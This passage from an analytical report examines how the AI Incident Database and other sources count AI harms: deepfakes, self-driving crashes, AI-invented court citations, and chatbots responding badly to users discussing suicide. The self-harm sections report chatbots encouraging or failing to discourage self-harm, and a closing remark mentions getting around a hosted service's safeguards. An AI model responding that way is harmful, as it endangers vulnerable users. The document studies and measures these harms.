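The National's count stopped halfway through 2025, which explains part of the gap with Cybernews but can't easily explain all of it. The National put deepfakes at almost a third of each year's incidents since 2023, which implies about 50 of the 163 it had for 2025. Cybernews counted 179 deepfakes among 346 incidents. If both used the same definition, more than two-thirds of the remaining incidents would have to be deepfakes. In Atherton's roundup for August to October 2025, deepfakes made up 38 of 101 incidents.

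The definitions also differ. The National counted audio or visual content that realistically replaces one person's face or voice with another's. That would leave out a wholly invented scene, such as the fake videos of the Louvre robbery in October 2025 (Incident 1273). TechRound describes Cybernews's 179 cases as involving "fake audio, video or images", which would include the Louvre videos, but the trade magazine Voice&Data describes the same cases as synthetic impersonation, which might not include them.

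The count by Abraham and colleagues provides clearer evidence that definitions affect the count. They found 106 more deepfakes than The National had about three months earlier, but by the two sources' figures, the whole database grew by only about 95 incidents in that time. Even if every new incident had been a deepfake, the two counts could not have used the same definition.

The mix of deepfake types also depends on the choice of sources. Cybernews found that 107 of its 179 deepfake cases (60 per cent) involved fraud. In Surfshark's combined data, fraud made up 31 per cent, explicit content 23 per cent and political material 22 per cent. A headline about "deepfake incidents" may therefore refer mainly to scams or mainly to other abuses, depending on who counted them.

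### Why totals cannot show growing danger

Mylius and McGregor, who co-wrote both *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* and the classification framework by Mengesha and colleagues, mainly object that a rising total can have several causes. People may be using AI more, each use may have become more likely to cause harm, or journalists and the public may have become more likely to report the harm. Abraham and colleagues warn that without extensive data on how widely people use AI, incident reports will probably make AI seem more hazardous when it is only more common.

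Total harm can rise while harm per use falls. Mengesha and colleagues estimate that US chatbot conversations about suicide or self-harm roughly tripled between 2024 and 2025, while those in which the chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it grew by a factor of about 1.7. By these estimates, the number of conversations with a harmful response rose, but their share of all conversations about suicide or self-harm fell.

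Many harms never reach the database. Someone has to notice the harm, recognise that AI was involved, keep a record and report it. The database then has to pick up the report and accept it. In the examples given by Mengesha and colleagues, a US chatbot whose shocking reply goes viral is likely to pass every stage, while a credit-scoring model that penalises people in certain postcodes of a non-English-speaking country will probably never appear. This makes the 2025 fall in discrimination reports hard to interpret, because slow and diffuse harms can disappear from the news without becoming rarer. The habits of a few people also matter, because 123 named contributors had supplied 4,932 of the 5,866 submissions by spring 2026.

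Fraud is especially hard to measure this way. Scammers don't publish how many people they approach, and failed attempts usually go unreported. Mengesha and colleagues used a language model to search the database for deepfake investment scams affecting US residents. The model found 21 matching incidents in 2025, and its estimates of the number of victims ranged from 23 to 970,166. The researchers called the trend "unclassifiable", although they thought it more likely than not that attempts were growing faster than losses. If so, the average attempt would be getting less successful even as scams took money from more people.

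These concerns explain why Abraham and colleagues singled out the Guardian's headline, writing that the newspaper had given an informal blog post "the imprimatur of a 'study'". Atherton's post was an editor's interpretation of 108 new entries, with no comparison group or statistical test. TechCentral.ie's *Deepfake fraud is increasingly widespread, according to study* (2026) repeated the label on 9 February, attributing the claim to "a study by the AI Incident Database".

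Abraham and colleagues took the coverage as a sign that the public wants such judgements and that whoever makes them has a responsibility to get them right. They proposed that panels of experts declare what stage a type of harm has reached, much as health agencies do during an epidemic. They preliminarily labelled deepfakes "endemic and unmitigated", meaning that incidents have settled at a persistently high level which no intervention has clearly reduced. The label relies on a rough estimate of how available deepfake software is. It is close to Atherton's view that the harm has become routine.

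### Where the two readings differ

The two sides of the dispute overlap. Mylius built the tracker's classification tool and supplied the Guardian's 11-month figure, and McGregor runs the organisation behind the database. Atherton gave feedback on the paper by Abraham and colleagues, and had earlier written with Paeth, McGregor and others, in the editors' lessons, that uncertainty in incident reporting is "unavoidable". As a result, the critics know the data well, but much of the analysis and much of the criticism come from the same small circle.

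Commentators on both sides agree that deepfake scams are a real and persistent problem, that the database misses most AI harm, and that media attention has contributed to the rise in entries. Booth quotes Atherton as calling all the reporting worldwide "a fraction of the lived realities" of people harmed by AI.

Commentators disagree about what a series of similar cases can prove. Atherton treats the repetition as evidence of an organised trade, and a few dozen well-documented scams can support that claim because it is about how the scammers operate. Mengesha and colleagues treat the same cases as a minimum for the amount of harm. To say whether the rate of harm is rising or falling, they would also need to know how many people the scammers tried to reach.

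The commentators also use different standards for what counts as getting worse. Atherton considers a fraud that keeps reaching new victims a growing problem, even if most people learn to ignore the advertisements. McGregor and his co-authors distinguish that growth in total harm from whether the technology has become more dangerous each time someone uses or encounters it.

Finally, commentators disagree about how much to say before better data exist. Atherton told Booth that present harms should not become "part of the background noise", and the February roundup made its claim without waiting for a measured rate. Mengesha and colleagues would rather leave a trend unclassified, which they consider a useful result because it shows governments which data to collect.

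## Tests of whether harm or reporting has grown

The number of incidents in a database is the product of three quantities:

recorded incidents = exposure × harm rate × share recorded

Exposure is the number of chances for harm, such as miles driven or conversations held. The harm rate is the number of harms per mile or conversation. The share recorded is the fraction of those harms that enter the database.

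Suppose people have one million conversations with a chatbot in a year, and one in 10,000 causes harm. That makes 100 harms, and if editors record 10 per cent of them, the database gains 10 entries. The next year people have four million conversations, the developer halves the harm rate to one in 20,000, and press interest doubles the share recorded to 20 per cent. There are now 200 harms and 40 new entries. Annual entries have risen fourfold, although total harm has only doubled and each conversation is half as risky. The database would also have gained 40 entries if use and press coverage had stayed the same and each conversation had become four times as risky.

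### The effect of editors' searches

The roundups show how much the share of incidents recorded can change. Between February and April 2026, Atherton ran "concentrated searches" of Balkan and southeastern European news and fact-checking sites for incidents that the editors had missed. Nine of the 22 scam IDs and three of the 16 political IDs in that roundup come from the region. Eight of these 12 events took place in 2023 or 2024, including a fake endorsement by the Croatian footballer Luka Modrić. Without the 12, scams would tie with political fakes at 13 IDs each instead of being the largest group.

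Atherton's search for older Kosovo cases also affected the next roundup, which includes 15 IDs from Kosovo. The political group grew from 16 IDs to 25, but it would have shrunk from 13 to 11 if Balkan cases were excluded from both periods.

Atherton's search explains only part of the Kosovo cluster. Nine of the 15 events took place between 30 April and 30 May 2026, shortly before a snap election on 7 June, and coverage of that election prompted the search. But an equally thorough search of another country's local press might well find just as many events.

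### Self-driving cars

California requires companies that test self-driving cars to report each collision within ten days and their total mileage every year. Researchers can therefore check the AI Incident Database against a count that does not depend on news coverage. In April 2026, Abraham and colleagues compared the two for January 2019 to February 2025. They give this period as 85 months, but the dates span 74.

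The two series of monthly totals had a correlation of 0.123, where 1 means a perfect linear relationship and 0 means none. Shifting one series by up to six months to allow for slow reporting raised the correlation to at most 0.199, which was not statistically significant.

The researchers also used the same rules to sort each month in both series into one of six phases, such as "rapid expansion". They used Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement expected by chance, to measure how well the two sets of labels matched. The labels matched in 15.3 per cent of months, compared with 9.7 per cent expected by chance, so kappa was only 0.062.

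Part of that low score was unavoidable because the database had no self-driving incident in 46 of the months, while California had at least one collision every month, so the labels for those months could not match. California's list also includes minor collisions within the state, while the database contains newsworthy events from other places too, and never more than four in a month. The test therefore shows that monthly changes in the database are a poor guide to how many collisions occur, but it does not show that editors missed serious crashes.

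Federal crash reports allow a better estimate of the harm rate. Mengesha and colleagues found 537 reports involving automated vehicles in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025. They estimated that these vehicles drove 57 million miles in 2024 and 187 million in 2025, so the crash rate fell from 9.4 to about 5.4 per million miles. The 2025 mileage depends on an assumption about Waymo's market share, but even the assumption that yields the fewest miles gives a rate of about 7.5.

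Individual articles can reveal details that monthly totals hide. Abraham and colleagues read the database's reports and identified three turning points in California: Waymo's first recorded incident in 2016, the arrival of its competitor Cruise by 2022, and Cruise's withdrawal after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian in 2023. But they had already analysed the state's collision data, so this was not a blind test.

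### Deepfakes

No regulator counts deepfakes or the people who make them, so Abraham and colleagues used substitutes. They estimated exposure from the number of stars on eight deepfake and voice-cloning projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Users star a project to bookmark it or show interest. The researchers halved each star's weight every 24 months. They used the volume of Google searches for "deepfake" as a substitute for press attention.

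They then fitted an equation to their 296 deepfake incidents:

log(expected incidents) = a + b₁ × time + b₂ × time² + b₃ × search interest + log(exposure)

Abraham and colleagues define "excess risk" as the difference between the logarithms of actual and expected incidents. They ran an algorithm that looks for shifts in a series' average, and it found a lasting rise in excess risk from March 2022. The raw count surged only in 2023, so they concluded that the underlying risk had risen about a year earlier.

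That date is uncertain, partly because the database had only about 15 deepfake incidents from March 2017 to February 2022, or one every four months, so a single extra article could noticeably change the early part of the series. When the researchers tried other settings, the main break also moved to dates between September 2021 and January 2023. The latest of these coincides with the surge in the raw count.

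Abraham and colleagues link the March 2022 break to the release of two face-swapping tools, Roop and FaceFusion. But they write in their appendix that Roop triggered a "2023 viral explosion", and both tools seem to date from 2023. If so, the tools cannot explain a change in early 2022, though they would fit the later surge well.

GitHub stars are also a weak measure of exposure because they reflect programmers' interest rather than how many fakes people make or how many victims see them. Someone who uses a commercial voice-cloning service or a "nudify" app may never visit GitHub. The equation also includes time as a variable, so it absorbs part of any steady rise. "Excess risk" is therefore a departure from a fitted curve, which makes it hard to interpret as the harm rate.

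The algorithm's settings affect the conclusion as well as the date. When the algorithm allowed more breaks, excess risk fell back almost to its long-term average from February 2025, even though those months had the highest count, at 13.2 incidents a month. This happened because the GitHub measure of exposure had grown so much. Abraham and colleagues leave open whether the danger had eased or the measure had just grown faster than the number of incidents.

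Their label for deepfakes, "endemic and unmitigated", is similarly fragile. Under the six-phase scheme they used for cars, the whole period since March 2022 counts as "endemic mitigated". They chose the more pessimistic label because they found no evidence that any outside measure had structurally reduced risk. They did find a significant drop after TikTok changed its policy in August 2020, but at the rates of that time, the six months they compared would have contained only one or two incidents.

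The model's estimate of the effect of press attention is also inconclusive. An increase of one standard deviation in searches went with 88 per cent more recorded incidents, but the estimate was too uncertain to rule out no effect (p = 0.121). The safest conclusion is that editors have recorded far more deepfake incidents since 2023 than before. The model cannot show whether deepfake tools became more harmful per use.

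### Chatbots and self-harm

Mengesha and colleagues began their study of chatbots and self-harm by searching the AI Incident Database with a language model. They found two matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025. The model estimated that the 12 entries represented between 10,014 and 110,025 harms.

Nearly all of those harms come from two entries, one about OpenAI's estimate of how many users show signs of suicidal thinking and the other about chatbot personas that seemed designed to promote harm. Only six of the 12 entries concern individual people, while three describe safety tests. From 2024 to 2025, individual cases rose threefold, entries sixfold and estimated harms at least 5,000-fold. The researchers' own rule is to draw no trend from the database if either year has fewer than three matches, so these entries cannot show whether harm or reporting has grown.

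The researchers therefore estimated exposure from other sources. They calculated that the number of people in the US using chatbots each week rose from 34 million in January 2024 to 243 million in December 2025. OpenAI had reported that about 0.15 per cent of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and the researchers applied that figure to all chatbots. To estimate harm, they used OpenAI's evaluations of its models and assumed that chatbots responded badly in 60 per cent of these conversations until July 2025, 20 per cent in August and September, and 8 per cent from October.

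| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Matching entries in the AI Incident Database | 2 | 12 |
| Estimated conversations about suicide or self-harm | 4 million | 12 million |
| Estimated conversations with a harmful response | 2.4 million | 4 million |
| Harmful share | 60% | 33% |

Mengesha and colleagues classified the trend as "mitigating", meaning that exposure is rising while the harm rate falls, and gave this a probability of 58.6 per cent. They put the chance that the trend was unclassifiable at 31.6 per cent, and that the harm rate was rising along with exposure at 9.8 per cent.

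The fall in the harm rate depends almost entirely on OpenAI's assessment of its own products. Because the researchers assumed a constant rate of 60 per cent until July 2025, all of the improvement comes from GPT-5, which OpenAI released that August. They applied the same percentages to other companies' chatbots, including companion apps popular with teenagers, even though most of the best-known deaths involve teenagers. The rate measures bad responses, so a fall does not necessarily mean fewer injuries or deaths per conversation.

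The paper could classify only two of its five questions, those about chatbots and self-driving cars. It lacked the data to classify the other three, which concern deepfake investment scams, AI-enabled cyberattacks on large financial firms, and wrongful arrests after facial recognition errors.

### Counts from other sources

The FBI's fraud figures come from complaints, so they do not depend on journalists. IC3 (2026), the annual report of the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center, has a section on AI in cybercrime. KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026) reports 22,364 AI-related complaints and $893 million in losses for 2025. Those losses are about 4 per cent of the $20.9 billion total reported in SecureWorld's *FBI* (2026).

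These figures confirm that AI-related fraud is widespread and that the AI Incident Database includes very little of it. For 2025, Mengesha and colleagues found 21 deepfake investment scams in the database, compared with about 4,400 investment fraud complaints to the FBI that mentioned AI. The FBI published no equivalent figure for 2024, so nobody can yet use its data to measure growth. Victims do not always know that a scammer used AI, and the FBI acknowledged that the true total may be higher, according to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*.

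Complaints about investment fraud of every kind, which can be compared between years, rose by roughly half in 2025, from about 48,000 in 2024. Entries in the AI Incident Database about deepfake investment scams rose by about 60 per cent, from 13 in 2024. With so few entries, the difference between the two growth rates means little. Deepfake scams may simply have grown along with investment fraud in general.

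Court decisions are stronger evidence of growth. Damien Charlotin, a researcher and law lecturer in Paris, keeps a list of decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI, usually false citations. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) put the total at 712 in late December 2025, about 90 per cent of them written that year. The list had 1,398 decisions by early May 2026 and 2,184 by 10 October, according to Vaquill (2026), a software vendor's blog.

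Charlotin therefore added about five decisions a day in both parts of 2026, compared with fewer than two a day written in 2025. Some of the rise may come from judges and opposing lawyers checking citations more carefully, and nobody knows how many court filings people write with AI. But a court has examined each case, so the list is more reliable than news reports as evidence that the problem has grown.

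Charlotin's list also shows which cases the press tends to ignore. Of its 50 latest decisions in early May, 28 involved people representing themselves. The AI Incident Database has some such cases, but its entries more often concern lawyers, prosecutors and well-known firms. The two sources can also date the same case differently. The AI Incident Database counts the Indian tribunal's reliance on non-existent precedents towards 2024 (Incident 1573), while Charlotin dates it to May 2026, when the Supreme Court took it up.

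For sexual images, Mengesha and colleagues recommend surveys of how many people have been victims, because the harm is now common enough for surveys to detect. Child-protection hotlines receive reports of AI-made abuse images that never appear in the news. Hotline totals can show that such material is circulating, but the totals also rise when platforms improve detection or change what they report.

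The front page of the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* (AIM) reports that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news, even as they seem to attract more coverage. At least part of the rise in incident reports may therefore reflect the growth of AI news. The falling share does not mean that harm is falling, however, because more articles about new products or share prices would also lower it.

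AIM is also not fully independent of the other sources. Its software combined the FBI's $893 million, a British fraud total and a report on gambling fraud in Africa into one "AI incident", OECD's *Global Surge in AI-Driven Fraud and Deepfake Scams*. Anyone who cited both AIM and the FBI as evidence of rising fraud could count the same losses twice.

### Who has the missing data

Private companies hold most of the missing figures. Chatbot developers can count conversations and check samples for harmful replies. OpenAI has published some results, but as of May 2026 Google had released no comparable figures for Gemini, the second most widely used chatbot. Social media companies know how many people saw a fraudulent advertisement before the company removed it. Police forces could count their facial recognition searches, but the US has no systematic record of searches by state and local police.

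When McGregor started the AI Incident Database, the plan was for companies and governments to collect and share incidents too. Eight years later, this has mostly not happened. McGregor (2026), in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, blames legal liability for companies' reluctance. A person suing over a defective product has to show harm, and a company's own detailed account of the failure could become evidence. In March 2026, a jury found Meta and Google liable in a trial over social media addiction, with about 2,000 similar lawsuits waiting on the outcome. Companies collect user complaints and bug reports, but they have good reason not to call them records of harm.

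Governments also face a political obstacle to publishing records of AI harms, because these records could expose powerful companies to lawsuits. By contrast, governments have shared data on software vulnerabilities for decades, and companies generally accept this because it helps everyone defend their systems. The EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 require companies to report some serious incidents to the authorities, but Mengesha and colleagues note that neither law requires the authorities to publish the reports. H.R. 9333, a bill introduced in Congress in June 2026, would define a wider range of incidents and create a path to federal reporting.

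McGregor advises governments to start with security incidents, where agreement is easiest, and to add other harms later. Security incidents could include some deepfakes. In the NIST talk, McGregor argued that misuse counts as a security incident when someone gets a hosted AI system to do something it is supposed to refuse. A deepfake made by getting around a commercial service's safeguards would qualify, but one made with free software on a scammer's own computer would not.
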